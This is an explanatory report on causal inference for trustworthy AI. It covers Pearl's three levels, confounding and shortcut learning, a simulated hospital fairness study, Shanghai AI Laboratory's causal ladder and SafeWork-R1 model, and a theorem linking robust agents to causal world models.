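# Causal Reasoning for Trustworthy AI: Interventions and Counterfactuals in Multimodal, Embodied and Agent Models

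## What does it mean for an AI system to reason about causes?

Causal reasoning means finding out what produces what, such as whether aspirin cures headaches, what happens to sales if a shop doubles its prices, or whether a driver would have stopped in time at a lower speed. Machine learning has mostly dealt with how well one thing predicts another. A system trained on text, images or recorded movements first learns which things tend to occur together. That is enough for many purposes, but its predictions can fail when someone acts on them or circumstances change, because things that used to occur together may stop doing so.

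Since the 1990s, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others have developed a mathematics of cause and effect. Many AI researchers now hope to use it to build systems that stay reliable outside their training conditions, either by specifying the causes explicitly or by training in ways that encourage causal behaviour. Some argue that any sufficiently robust agent must have a causal model of its surroundings. To judge such claims, we need a fairly precise idea of what a causal question is, and Pearl's classification is the usual starting point.

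### Three levels of question

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorted questions into three levels.

| Level | Typical question | Notation |
|---|---|---|
| Association (seeing) | What does a symptom suggest about the disease? | P(y given x) |
| Intervention (doing) | If I take aspirin, will my headache go? | P(y given do(x)) |
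| Counterfactual (imagining) | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? | P(y_x given x′, y′) |

The last expression is the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′.

Pearl's rule is that answering a question requires information from the same level as the question or a higher one. For example, the shop that wants to double its prices may have sales records from weeks when the price was high, but the price was high for some reason, perhaps a shortage, and customers were reacting to the shortage too. The records alone cannot separate the effect of the price from the effect of the shortage. By contrast, a model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer questions about interventions, and a model that can answer those can also predict what happens when nobody intervenes.

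### Structural causal models and the do-operator

A structural causal model determines the answers to all three kinds of question. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it by four parts: background variables U, whose values come from outside the model; the variables V that the model explains; one function for each variable in V, which computes its value from its direct causes and background variables; and a probability distribution over U. The functions run only from cause to effect. If rain makes mud, the function for mud takes rain as an input, and it can't be rearranged into a function for rain.

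The causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable whose function uses it. It contains less information than the full model because it shows which variables affect which, but not how. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) includes a table comparing kinds of model. According to the table, a causal graph together with its probabilities can predict the effects of interventions but can't answer counterfactual questions, which require the full model's equations. A purely statistical model can do neither, but it can be learned from ordinary data. The table has a question mark for whether the causal models can be learned that way.

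An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function that normally produces X with the constant x. It leaves every other function and the distribution of U unchanged. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this with two dice, where X is the sum of the throws and Y is the difference. Someone who observes that the sum is 2 knows that the difference is 0, because both dice must show a one. The intervention do(X = 2) is like having the person who reads out the sum announce "two" whatever the dice show. The announcement then carries no information about the dice, so the probability that the difference is 0 remains one in six.

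### A worked case of confounding

Two things can correlate because they share a cause, called a confounder. Ganguly, Fazlija and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems*, repeat a well-known example: countries that eat more chocolate win more Nobel prizes per head, presumably because prosperity leads to both.

An example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Suppose half of a country's patients live in the north and half in the south, and let Z be the region. Pneumonia, Y, is present in 80% of northern patients and 20% of southern ones. Hospitals sometimes leave a metal token, X, on their X-ray scans. It appears on 90% of northern scans and 10% of southern ones. The token has no effect on patients' lungs.

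Of the scans with a token, nine in ten are northern. So

P(Y=1 given X=1) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

Now let someone put a token on every scan in the country. That cuts the link between region and token, and the patients are again half northern and half southern:

P(Y=1 given do(X=1)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

The two sums differ only in their weights. The sum for seeing weights each region by how common it is among scans with a token, while the sum for doing weights it by how common it is among all scans. Pearl gives the general form of the sum for doing as an adjustment formula: P(y given do(x)) is the sum, over all values z, of P(y given x, z) × P(z). This formula lets us calculate the effect of an intervention from ordinary records, provided that Z is recorded and that X and Y have no other common cause. Pearl notes that in a graph where Z affects both X and Y, and X may also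 affect Y, no pattern in the records of the three variables could contradict the assumption that there is no other common cause.

Confounding can also reverse the sign of an effect. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a population in which 74% of the patients who take a drug survive, against 32% of those who do not. Yet only 25% would survive if everyone were given the drug, compared with 40% if no one were. The drug helps people with a natural resistance to the disease and kills the rest, but doctors prescribe it mainly to patients with high blood pressure, all of whom are resistant in this population.

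### Shortcuts and distribution shift

Suppose a program sees only the corner of each scan and predicts pneumonia whenever a token is there. It is right 74% of the time. A program that uses the region instead is right 80% of the time. The gap is small, and if the region isn't recorded, the token is the best clue available. Then hospital practice changes, but the disease does not.

| How tokens and regions are linked | Accuracy, going by token | Accuracy, going by region |
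|---|---|---|
| As in training: mostly northern scans | 74% | 80% |
| No link: half of all scans, at random | 50% | 80% |
| Reversed: mostly southern scans | 26% | 80% |

In the reversed case, the token program would have done better by guessing the opposite of what it had learned. A change like this between training and use is a distribution shift. Schölkopf and colleagues treat such shifts as interventions, intended or not, in which one mechanism in the system changes and the others stay the same. *Position* (Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) defines robustness as bounded error across a stated family of environments. The family has to be stated because no predictor, causal or otherwise, is robust to every change. The program that goes by region is unaffected by any change in the use of tokens, but an outbreak that raised the southern pneumonia rate to 80% would bring it down to 50% as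 well.

Relying on the token is an example of what *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls a shortcut: a rule that does well on standard tests but fails under harder conditions. The invented case is based on a real one described in the paper, in which a classifier detected pneumonia in scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there. Another network recognised cows on grass but missed them on beaches. The usual test, on held-out examples from the same collection, cannot detect these shortcuts because those examples contain the same tokens and grass, and more data of the same kind does not help either.

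An AI system can sometimes rely safely on cues that are not causal. *Feature salience* (2026), a study of methods for explaining models' predictions, argues that learning from confounded associations is not in itself a problem and that the harm comes from unstable confounding relations. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) work through a skin-cancer example in which a model moves between populations with different skin tones. The causes of the disease remain valid predictors, and so does a symptom that the move does not affect, although it causes nothing. A model that also uses this symptom may well perform better than one that uses the causes alone. Deciding which cues are safe therefore requires knowing what will change.

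### Counterfactuals in three steps

Questions about a particular past case need an additional method. *Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2013) gives a three-step procedure: abduction, action and prediction.

Suppose a car's stopping distance is 2 × speed + U, where U covers everything else that affects the distance on that occasion, such as a wet road, worn tyres or a slow driver. A car travelling at speed 10 stopped after a distance of 23. What would its stopping distance have been at speed 6?

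1. Abduction: infer the background factor from what happened. Since 23 = 2 × 10 + U, U was 3.
2. Action: replace whatever determined the speed with the constant 6.
3. Prediction: compute the outcome with the same U. The distance would have been 2 × 6 + 3 = 15.

An intervention question would have a different answer. If U averages zero over all drives, cars made to travel at speed 6 stop after 12 on average. The counterfactual answer is 15 because it concerns this car on this road. Often the evidence does not determine U exactly. The abduction step then gives a probability for each possible value, and the prediction averages over them.

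In the drug example, the procedure shows that the doctors had been choosing the right patients to treat, even though giving the drug to everyone would be very harmful. Only about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have lived with the drug, while about 90% of the untreated patients who survived would have died with it.

No trial could have produced those two percentages, because a trial cannot give the drug to a patient who has already died without it. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) likewise lists ordinary interventions as trials that someone could run, but lists a quantity that combines a patient's outcome with treatment and the same patient's outcome without it as an assumption. Some counterfactuals can still be estimated. Pearl notes that, with the right background measurements, researchers can estimate how the people who took a treatment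 would have fared on average without it.

### Why data from one level do not settle the next

The examples so far assumed that the equations were known, but in practice they are unknown and only data are available. The token example shows how little associations reveal about causes. Suppose the records contain region, token and disease for millions of patients. The same records would arise if tokens determined the region and the region determined the disease, a chain from X to Z to Y. In that case, adding a token to every scan would raise the pneumonia rate to 74%. People can dismiss this as absurd because of what they know about tokens and regions, but the data do not rule it out. A lack of correlation does not prove a lack of effect either. Bareinboim and colleagues build a model in which treatment and recovery are statistically independent, although treating everyone would raise the recovery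 rate from one half to three quarters.

Even experiments cannot always distinguish between two causal models. Let X and U be two fair coins. In one model, Y = U, so X has no effect on Y. In the other, Y = X xor U, which means that Y is 1 when exactly one of the two coins is 1. Passive observation cannot distinguish the models because each combination of X and Y occurs a quarter of the time in both. Experiments on X or Y cannot distinguish them either, because in both models Y is still a fair coin when X is set to 0 or 1, and X is still a fair coin when Y is set.

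In a single case with X = 1 and Y = 0, the two models imply different values for what Y would have been had X been 0. Under Y = U, the background coin must have been 0, so Y would still have been 0. Under Y = X xor U, the coin must have been 1, so Y would have been 1. If X is a treatment and Y is survival, the first model implies that the patient would have died anyway, and the second implies that the treatment killed the patient. Even a perfect randomised trial of unlimited size could not determine which is true, because it would show no average effect under either model.

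Bareinboim and colleagues proved the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that the three levels of association, intervention and counterfactual stay distinct for almost every structural causal model. In such models, even complete knowledge of the facts at one level leaves some facts at the next level open. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of being an exception. The few exceptions all occur between intervention and counterfactual, and *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) gives fully deterministic models as the simplest.

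The theorem guarantees only that some higher-level question stays open, which may not be the question a doctor or an engineer cares about. It also concerns data without assumptions. With a trustworthy causal graph, many questions become answerable, as with the adjustment formula. But the theorem does imply that neither more data of the same kind nor more computing power will make assumptions unnecessary.

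Pearl concluded in 2018 that learning systems operated almost entirely at the level of association. That conclusion now needs some qualification, because a system that acts and observes the results gathers interventional data. Bareinboim and colleagues place reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) at the level of intervention. A language model's training text also contains the reported results of many experiments, but this doesn't show that the model can do more than repeat them.

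### The systems in question

This report discusses three kinds of system. A vision-language model takes images or video together with text and produces text, such as an answer to a question about a photograph. A vision-language-action model takes images and an instruction and produces a robot's movements or a vehicle's path. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) describes the robot versions as using a vision-language model to process the camera image and the instruction, after which either the same network or a separate "action expert" turns the result into movement. A language-model agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, such as running code or a search, and reads the result before choosing the next one.

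Robot models can learn shortcuts too. Gerigk and colleagues trained robot models in simulation on two tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle. A model could therefore identify the task from the angle and succeed without using the instruction. They then paired each task's instruction with the other task's camera angle. Several models went for the bowl that matched the angle, although at least one small model did not. The confounder is how the demonstrations were recorded, which determined both the task and the view.

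### Three things that go by the name of causal reasoning

Researchers use "causal reasoning" for at least three different things, and success at one is weak evidence about the others.

The most familiar form of causal reasoning in AI is answering causal questions in words. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes recalling causal knowledge from the training text from working out an answer. (It calls these level 1 and level 2, which are unrelated to Pearl's levels.) Counterfactual questions are a natural test because their answers are less likely to be in the text. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) says that the model has to recognise that the question changes the situation, and then reason consistently within the changed one. Sceptics call language models "causal parrots". *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) summarises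 their argument that the models recite causal facts from their training data without doing any inference. A model that only recites can still be useful, as long as the questions stay close to what people have already written down.

Acting on a causal model is a separate ability that doesn't require language. It usually relies on a world model, which predicts how the surroundings will respond to an action. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) points out that such a model takes the action as a separate input, much as the do-operator does, but that training on passive recordings can still teach it spurious correlations. In the stopping-distance example, careful drivers slow down on wet roads, so low speeds go with slippery surfaces in recordings of their driving. A model with no information about the wetness may learn that slowing down hardly shortens the stop, and a planner that relied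 on it would brake too late. Most planning of this sort is at the level of intervention. Schölkopf and colleagues remark that reinforcement-learning researchers sometimes use "counterfactuals" to mean estimates of future reward given the present state and a chosen action, which are closer to interventions.

In the remaining sense, the AI system is the thing under study. Researchers change a model's input or its internal workings and measure how its output changes. Gerigk and colleagues blocked the action part of a robot model from reading the image, or the instruction, at one layer after another, to find out which of the two controlled the movement. They also ran the same image through the model under both instructions with its random noise held fixed. This is a counterfactual in Pearl's full sense, with the same U and a different X. It can be measured directly because researchers can rerun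 a network under the same conditions, which they cannot do with a patient. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) argues that the structure of language models makes their counterfactual and observational distributions take the same form, at least when one conditions only on the model's starting input. Experiments like these can establish what causes a model's output, but they do not show that the model itself represents causes, since one could run the same kind of experiment on a thermostat.

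## What would causal methods do for trustworthy AI?

People usually want an AI system to treat people fairly, protect their data, keep working when conditions change and make decisions that someone can understand. Improving one of these often makes another worse, and can also reduce accuracy. Binkyte and colleagues argue that designers can use a causal graph to find where these conflicts come from and avoid some of them. Shanghai AI Laboratory has organised a programme of safety research around Pearl's three levels. Its proposal uses similar terms but, unlike that of Binkyte and colleagues, does not use causal models.

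### Trust as stability under change

Binkyte and colleagues restate each aim as a demand for invariance, meaning that the model's behaviour should stay stable when something else changes.

| Aim | What changes | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | A protected attribute, such as age or sex | Behave the same |
| Privacy | One person's record in the training data | Behave almost the same |
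| Robustness | The environment, such as the hospital or the population | Keep its error within a bound |
| Explainability | Features that should matter, and features that should not | Respond predictably to the former and ignore the latter |

For a language model, a fairness test might replace "he" with "she" in a request for a recommendation letter and check that the two letters are equivalent. Privacy has an exact standard called differential privacy. Take any two training sets D and D′ that differ in one person's data. A training procedure M meets the standard if, for every set S of possible results,

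P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in S).

One person's record can make a result at most about 11% more likely with ε = 0.1, and at most about 2.7 times as likely with ε = 1. Developers usually get a smaller ε by adding more random noise, which lowers accuracy.

Training for accuracy conflicts with all of these aims because it encourages a model to use every cue that predicts well in the training data, including cues correlated with age or with a particular hospital. Even two definitions of fairness can conflict. Demographic parity requires a program to flag the same share of each group, while equalised odds requires it to have the same error rates in each group. Suppose 40% of older patients and 20% of younger ones return to hospital within a month, and the program flags 80% of those who return and 10% of those who don't, whatever their age. Equalised odds holds, but the program flags 0.4 × 0.8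 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 38% of older patients and 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 24% of younger ones. The gap is (0.8 − 0.1) × (0.4 − 0.2), or 14 percentage points. Whether or not the program uses a causal graph, the gap disappears only if the groups return at the same rate or the program flags patients who return and patients who don't equally often.

A causal graph can separate the reasons for the difference between the groups. Older patients may return more often partly because their laboratory results are worse and partly because of the kind of insurance they have. A designer who accepts only the first reason can keep the path through laboratory results and block the path through insurance, which Binkyte and colleagues call selective invariance. A penalty on the overall gap between the groups cannot treat the two paths differently, because both contribute to the same number. People still have to decide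 which paths are acceptable. Binkyte and colleagues concede that some disputes about fairness are about values, and that in those cases a graph only makes the choice visible.

*Causality Is Key to Understand and Balance Multiple Goals in Trustworthy ML* (Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) makes an earlier version of the argument and applies it to COMPAS, an American dataset of risk scores for reoffending in which Black defendants were more likely to get a high-risk label. The proposed explanation is that heavier policing of mainly Black neighbourhoods is a confounder, so a fairer score would adjust for it. This adjustment works only if someone has measured the policing and drawn the causal graph correctly.

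Binkyte and colleagues argue that causal knowledge becomes necessary when an AI system must meet several demands at once, because its designer then has to distinguish stable mechanisms from spurious correlations, and observational data are generally not enough to do that. They accept that statistical methods may be enough for a single aim under a limited, known kind of change, such as making predictions independent of sex in a fixed dataset. Their argument seems right, but a designer who needs causal knowledge may still be unable to get it.

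Binkyte and colleagues say that causal reasoning resolves the conflict between robustness and accuracy by aiming for accuracy under interventions instead of accuracy on the training distribution. This solution also works partly by changing the goal. A hospital whose conditions never changed would still lose some accuracy if its model gave up a useful shortcut.

### The hospital simulation

To illustrate the argument, Binkyte and colleagues built a structural causal model of patients who may or may not return to hospital within 30 days. It has six variables:

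- A is the patient's age group, set by a fair coin.
- E is the hospital, one of three with equal probability.
- X1 is a laboratory measurement, equal to 0.8 × A plus noise.
- Z is the type of insurance, which depends strongly on age (a coefficient of 2.5).
- X2 is an artefact of the hospital's imaging or record-keeping. It averages 0, 1.5 and 3 at the three hospitals and has no effect on patients.
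- Y is readmission. It happens when 1.5 × X1 + 1.5 × Z + 0.2 × A, plus a term for hospital policy, a constant and noise, passes a threshold.

Age therefore affects readmission in three ways. The difference between the age groups adds 1.2 to the readmission score through the laboratory measurement (0.8 × 1.5) and 0.2 directly, and a change of insurance type adds 1.5. Binkyte and colleagues treat the laboratory path as legitimate and the other two as unfair. The hospitals' policies really affect readmission, so a good model should account for them and ignore the artefact.

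The text and appendix describe five methods, although the caption of the main results chart mentions six.

| Method | Inputs | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | A, X1, X2, Z | Ordinary logistic regression |
| Privacy | A, X1, X2, Z | Adds random noise to every input |
| Fairness | X1, X2, Z | Penalises any gap between the average predictions for the two age groups |
| Partial implicit causal | X1, X2, Z | Trains on varied hospitals and on copies of patients with a redrawn insurance type |
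| Explicit causal | X1, E | Drops every input that the graph marks as unfair or irrelevant |

Each run used 6,000 simulated patients, 70% of them for training. The paper presents the averages over five runs as charts, so the ranking of the methods is more informative than the size of the gaps.

The privacy method added noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 to inputs with a standard deviation of 1. Accuracy fell, and an attacker could still guess a patient's insurance type from the laboratory measurement, since age influences both. The fairness penalty nearly eliminated the model's use of insurance. It also weakened the legitimate laboratory path, and a larger share of the remaining variation in the predictions came from the artefact.

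The explicit causal method came first on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability. Its wins on fairness and explainability follow from how Binkyte and colleagues defined those scores. Their fairness score measures how much a prediction changes when the insurance type changes, and the explicit model does not take insurance as an input. Their explainability score is the share of variation in the predictions that comes from X1 and E, which are the explicit model's only inputs. They acknowledge that the model's perfect explainability score is trivial.

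The explicit model's higher accuracy is more surprising, because age and insurance do affect readmission in these equations, and dropping them discards useful information. But it was also the only model given the hospital's identity, while the others had only the artefact as a noisy sign of it. Binkyte and colleagues defend this by arguing that a designer knows to include the hospital because of the graph. Perhaps that is so, but a designer without a graph might well think of including it too.

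For the robustness test, they trained the models without the third hospital, then tested them on it using the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. The partial implicit method, which combined two techniques, beat the explicit one on this test. The first technique, GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), concentrates training on the groups, here hospitals, with the highest error. The second makes copies of patients with an insurance type drawn from the distribution for the other age group, leaving X1 and X2 unchanged. These copies are not counterfactuals in Pearl's full sense, because the method draws a new insurance type without first inferring the patient's own background factors.

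The correct graph did not guarantee success at the new hospital because it shows that the hospital affects readmission, but not by how much. The policy term was 0.2 and 0.8 at the two training hospitals and −0.3 at the new one, which no one could have predicted from the graph. The implicit method also trained on four extra synthetic hospitals that the explicit method never received. Binkyte and colleagues attribute the implicit method's advantage to this variety, but their comparison cannot separate the effect of the training technique from that of the extra data. A real developer would also have to find those extra hospitals.

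All these results come from one constructed model with linear scores, a single set of coefficients and a graph that was correct because the researchers wrote it. They did not vary the coefficients, change the graph or try nonlinear mechanisms. They call the simulation a proof of concept and say they cannot claim the pattern would survive such changes. The simulation shows that selective invariance can work when the designer knows the graph, but it does not test what happens when the graph is wrong.

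### The claimed link with privacy

Binkyte and colleagues also claim that causal models reveal less about the people in their training data. A model that has memorised accidental patterns tends to behave differently on records it was trained on, which helps an attacker work out whether a particular person's record was in the training set (a membership inference attack). A model that relies on stable causes should have fewer accidental patterns for an attacker to exploit. They cite a 2020 paper by Tople and colleagues, which they say found that causal models resist these attacks better and achieve comparable privacy with less loss of accuracy. The 2025 version of Binkyte and colleagues' paper had described the Tople result as one about adversarial robustness, which is a different property: resistance to deliberately altered inputs.

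The hospital simulation does not test this claim, because its attacker tried to infer a patient's insurance type rather than whether the patient was in the training data. Binkyte and colleagues say that membership attacks could produce a different ranking and would typically favour formal differential privacy.

The 2025 version cites Tschantz and colleagues, who define a privacy violation as a causal effect. Differential privacy fits this definition well because it limits how much a change to one person's data can affect the result. But a developer can guarantee this limit without knowing anything about causes in the outside world. A causal graph might still help the developer choose where to add noise. If a program scrambles age and education separately, it may produce a record of a five-year-old with a bachelor's degree. Scrambling linked variables together avoids such records, which reduce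 accuracy and help an attacker spot how the program altered the data.

### Explicit and implicit methods

In explicit causal methods, developers write down a graph or a structural causal model and use it in training or decisions. Other people can then inspect the assumptions and trace a failure to a particular path. However, a wrong arrow leads the developer to enforce the wrong invariance, and graphs become harder to specify as the number of variables grows. Experts can plausibly draw a graph for a dozen entries in a medical record, but nobody can draw one for everything in the training data of a vision-language model.

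Implicit causal methods encourage similar behaviour without a graph, through varied data, counterfactual examples or the training objective. They also rely on assumptions, chiefly that the training environments differ in the right ways. If every training hospital put metal tokens mostly on scans from the north, comparing those hospitals would make the token look like a stable cue.

Binkyte and colleagues distinguish three stages at which causal methods can enter the development of a large model.

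| Stage | What developers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Change the training data or the representations that the model learns | Generating counterfactual examples |
| Post-training | Constrain how outputs respond to changed inputs | Fine-tuning a model to ignore an irrelevant change of name |
| Auditing | Measure effects inside a finished model | Activation patching, which replaces internal values and records how the output changes |

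Large models rely mainly on implicit methods, because building a causal graph of everything in their training data is infeasible. Binkyte and colleagues expect developers to combine these methods with explicit constraints on particular behaviours. They see post-training as the main stage for enforcing fairness and robustness, partly because it needs less causal data than pre-training, for which data from real interventions are scarce and expensive. Auditing can reveal a problem even in a model whose developers never considered causes, but it does not fix the problem.

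The category of implicit methods is very broad, including diverse data, sparsity (making a model rely on few features or connections) and interaction with an environment. GroupDRO needs only data sorted into groups, with no notion of cause. If almost any training that improves robustness counts as implicitly causal, the success of such training is weak evidence that causality in particular helps. Better evidence would show that causal knowledge helped developers choose what to vary. In a small example from the simulation, the researchers had to know that insurance was an unfair proxy before they could decide to redraw it.

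### Would scale or symbolic methods be enough?

According to Binkyte and colleagues, the dominant rival view is that developers should keep scaling up their models and that causal methods are impractical. They reply that explicit, implicit or mixed causal guidance can be feasible and make better use of data. Their simulation is barely relevant to this claim, because it used small regression models with a handful of inputs. The two sides may be closer than they sound, since larger training sets are usually more varied, and varied data is one of the implicit methods. The remaining dispute is whether useful variety comes with scale or whether someone has to design it.

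Another rival is symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as logical rules and formal concepts. Binkyte and colleagues grant that it supports explanation and can generalise from little data, but object that symbolic systems model static relationships, while causal models describe how changing one variable affects others. This objection is too broad, since symbolic planning programs have listed the effects of actions since the 1970s. Structural causal models have a clearer advantage on questions about a particular past case, where the answer depends on unobserved background factors.

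Other critics accept that causal knowledge would be valuable but doubt that AI systems can learn it. Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that observational data do not reveal the separate factors that produced them without added assumptions. Rosenfeld and colleagues found in 2021 that invariant risk minimisation, a well-known implicit method, fails when there are too few training environments. Binkyte and colleagues accept both results and conclude that developers need more varied environments and benchmarks. Their conclusion is reasonable, but they thereby concede that implicit methods carry no general guarantee.

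### The Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI

Shanghai AI Laboratory has a more ambitious plan, which covers safety research up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly human breadth of ability. MERICS's *Profile Shanghai AI Lab driving both AI safety and development* counts state-backed laboratories like this one among the leaders of advanced AI development in China. *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, December 2024) proposed a guiding principle and a "Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI".

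The AI-45° Law is the principle that safety and capability should grow together. On a chart with capability on one axis and safety on the other, development should follow the diagonal. *R2AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that short departures are tolerable, but a long period below the line risks catastrophe and a long period above it may hold back innovation needlessly. Despite its name, the law is a policy recommendation. Safety and capability have no common unit, so the angle depends on how one draws the axes. The laboratory's risk assessment, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025), uses the principle more practically, sorting risks in seven domains into green, yellow and red zones.

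The ladder is modelled on Pearl's levels and has three layers: approximate alignment, intervenable and reflectable. Yang and colleagues add five levels of trustworthiness, for perception, reasoning, decision-making, autonomy and collaboration. These describe what people could trust a system to do, from interpreting its inputs correctly to working with others. Sun and colleagues revised the ladder nine months later.

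| Pearl's level | Layer in 2024 | A technique placed there in 2024 | Techniques at the matching level in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Approximate alignment | Supervised fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, training on human feedback, activation steering |
| Intervention | Intervenable | Training on human feedback | Monitoring outputs and stopping unsafe ones, altering unsafe internal circuits |
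| Counterfactual | Reflectable | Self-reflection | Imitating safe reasoning and anticipating risks |

The 2025 version has two levels above these. In one, safety mechanisms adapt as the system and its surroundings change. In the other, the system can prove its safety guarantees mathematically.

The match with Pearl's levels is an analogy. In training on human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind people preferred. Calling this interventional has some basis, since the model acts and receives a response. But the term describes how developers gathered the data, and a model trained on that data may still be unable to predict the effects of interventions in the world.

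Self-reflection is even further from what Pearl means by a counterfactual. A model can reread its draft and correct a mistake without going through abduction, action and prediction, though it might go through them if the question required it.

The revision shows how loose the mapping is. Yang and colleagues placed training on human feedback at the intervention level. Sun and colleagues moved it to the bottom level, which they describe as "static and correlation-based", although the technique had not changed. They also put activation steering at the bottom, even though it sets a model's internal values from outside and so is literally an intervention. This could not happen if the placements followed from Pearl's definitions. Pearl's levels also come with theorems about which questions at one level can and cannot be answered with information from the level below. Neither version of the ladder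 has comparable results for its own layers. The ladder may still be a useful way to organise research, but Pearl's theorems don't support it.

### What the laboratory built

*SafeWork-R1* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025) presents the programme's best-documented product, a vision-language model. The laboratory fine-tuned an existing open model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, on worked examples of reasoning. It then trained the model through several rounds of reinforcement learning, in which separate "verifier" models scored its answers for safety, values and knowledge.

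The average safety rate on four benchmarks rose from 63.4% to 89.2%, compared with 84.1% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Most of the improvement came from a test of harmless-looking inputs that can lead to an unsafe answer, where the rate rose from 38.2% to 90.5%. The average on five tests of multimodal reasoning also rose, from 61.2% to 68.9%. On IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, the score fell from 86.3% to 74.9%. The laboratory calls this loss of more than eleven points "no significant drop", which is hard to accept.

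Causal methods played no identifiable part in these results. The training used neither a causal graph nor a structural causal model. The closest step was in preparing the worked examples, when the developers counted patterns of reasoning, including causal inference, and added examples of the rarer ones. No experiment isolates the effect of that step.

*SafeWork-R1* describes two methods of "intervention", in the everyday sense of stepping in. In the automatic method, the model proposes four continuations at each step and other models pick the best. This raised a safety score from 77.1 to 93.8 on the laboratory's own test prompts. In the manual method, a user corrects the model's written reasoning, and the model tries the question again with a condensed version of the correction.

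The laboratory's explanation of why the model became safer also goes beyond its evidence. The researchers found moments during an answer, often at words such as "avoid" and "remember", when the model's internal state became much more informative about a safe reference answer. They infer that the model is steering itself towards safer text at these points, but mutual information, the quantity they used, measures association. To support the inference, they would need to change the internal state at those moments and see whether the answers became less safe.

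*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the laboratory, uses automated trials to choose safety-training recipes instead of deriving them from a causal model. One candidate method pairs harmful requests with harmless ones that look similar, so the model learns to respond to the harm and not to the wording. This would count as an implicit causal method under the broad definition that Binkyte and colleagues use.

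## Does safe and robust behaviour require a causal model?

SafeWork-R1 became safer on its benchmarks without being given a causal graph. A supporter of causal methods could reply that any sufficiently robust system must have learned a causal model during training, even if its developers didn't intend it. This idea goes back at least to 1970, when Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the "good regulator theorem", which people often take to mean that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) point out that the actual theorem is much weaker and that a trivial controller can satisfy it, and they prove a stronger theorem.

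### The robust-agents theorem

In their setting, an agent makes one decision in an environment whose variables form a causal graph. A utility function gives a number for how good the result is. A policy is a rule for choosing the decision from whatever the agent observes, and the agent's regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy:

regret = E[U under the best policy] − E[U under the agent's policy].

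The environment can change through "local interventions", which alter a variable without reference to any other. An intervention might fix the variable at a constant, shift it by a set amount or turn every yes into a no. A mixture, in which one intervention happens with probability q and another with probability 1 − q, also counts. The agent receives a description of the change and has to choose well without retraining.

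Richens and Everitt proved that if the agent has zero regret under every such mixture, then in almost every environment its choices determine the causal graph and the probabilities for all the variables that affect the utility, directly or indirectly. The exceptions are finely tuned, such as cases where a variable changes how widely the utility varies but never its average.

Real agents are imperfect, so a second theorem allows regret of up to δ. The agent's choices then determine an approximate model, which may lack some weak arrows and whose errors grow in proportion to δ as long as δ is small. A third theorem proves the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find low-regret policies for these changes, with regret that grows in proportion to the model's errors.

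### How a changed decision reveals a probability

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a program sends ambulances down either a short road, which may be icy, or a long road, which never is. The short road is worth 10 when clear and 0 when icy, and the long road is always worth 6. The council sometimes salts the short road. An observer knows these values but not how salt affects ice, and can only ask the program which road it would choose under various conditions.

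If someone has salted the short road, the program chooses it. If someone has hosed it down to make it icy, the program chooses the long road. The observer now describes a mixture: with probability q someone has salted the road, and otherwise someone has iced it. Let p be the chance of ice on a salted road. The short road is then worth 10 × q × (1 − p). Suppose the program switches to the short road when q passes 0.75. At that point the two roads must be equally good, so

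10 × 0.75 × (1 − p) = 6, which gives p = 0.2.

The observer then asks about nights when someone has stopped the council from salting. The program prefers the long road, so this time the observer mixes in a road that someone has cleared of ice. If the program switches when the unsalted road has probability 0.8, then 10 × (1 − 0.8 × p′) = 6, and the chance of ice without salt, p′, is 0.5. Salt therefore reduces the chance of ice from 50% to 20%. If salt had no effect and the council salted roads that were already icy, the two probabilities would have been equal.

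A similar question about ordinary nights might show a 25% chance of ice. If salting and ice have no common cause, the council must be salting on five nights in six, because 5/6 × 0.2 + 1/6 × 0.5 = 0.25. The observer has now recovered the whole causal model of salt and ice from choices of road alone. For larger graphs, the proof starts with the variables that directly affect the utility and works back to their causes.

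With regret of up to 0.4, the program may choose either road when their values differ by 0.4 or less. In the first test it could switch roads anywhere between q = 0.7 and q = 0.8, so the observer's estimate of p could be anything from 14% to 25%. With regret of up to 0.8, the range is about 8% to 29%, twice as wide.

### How much do the assumptions carry?

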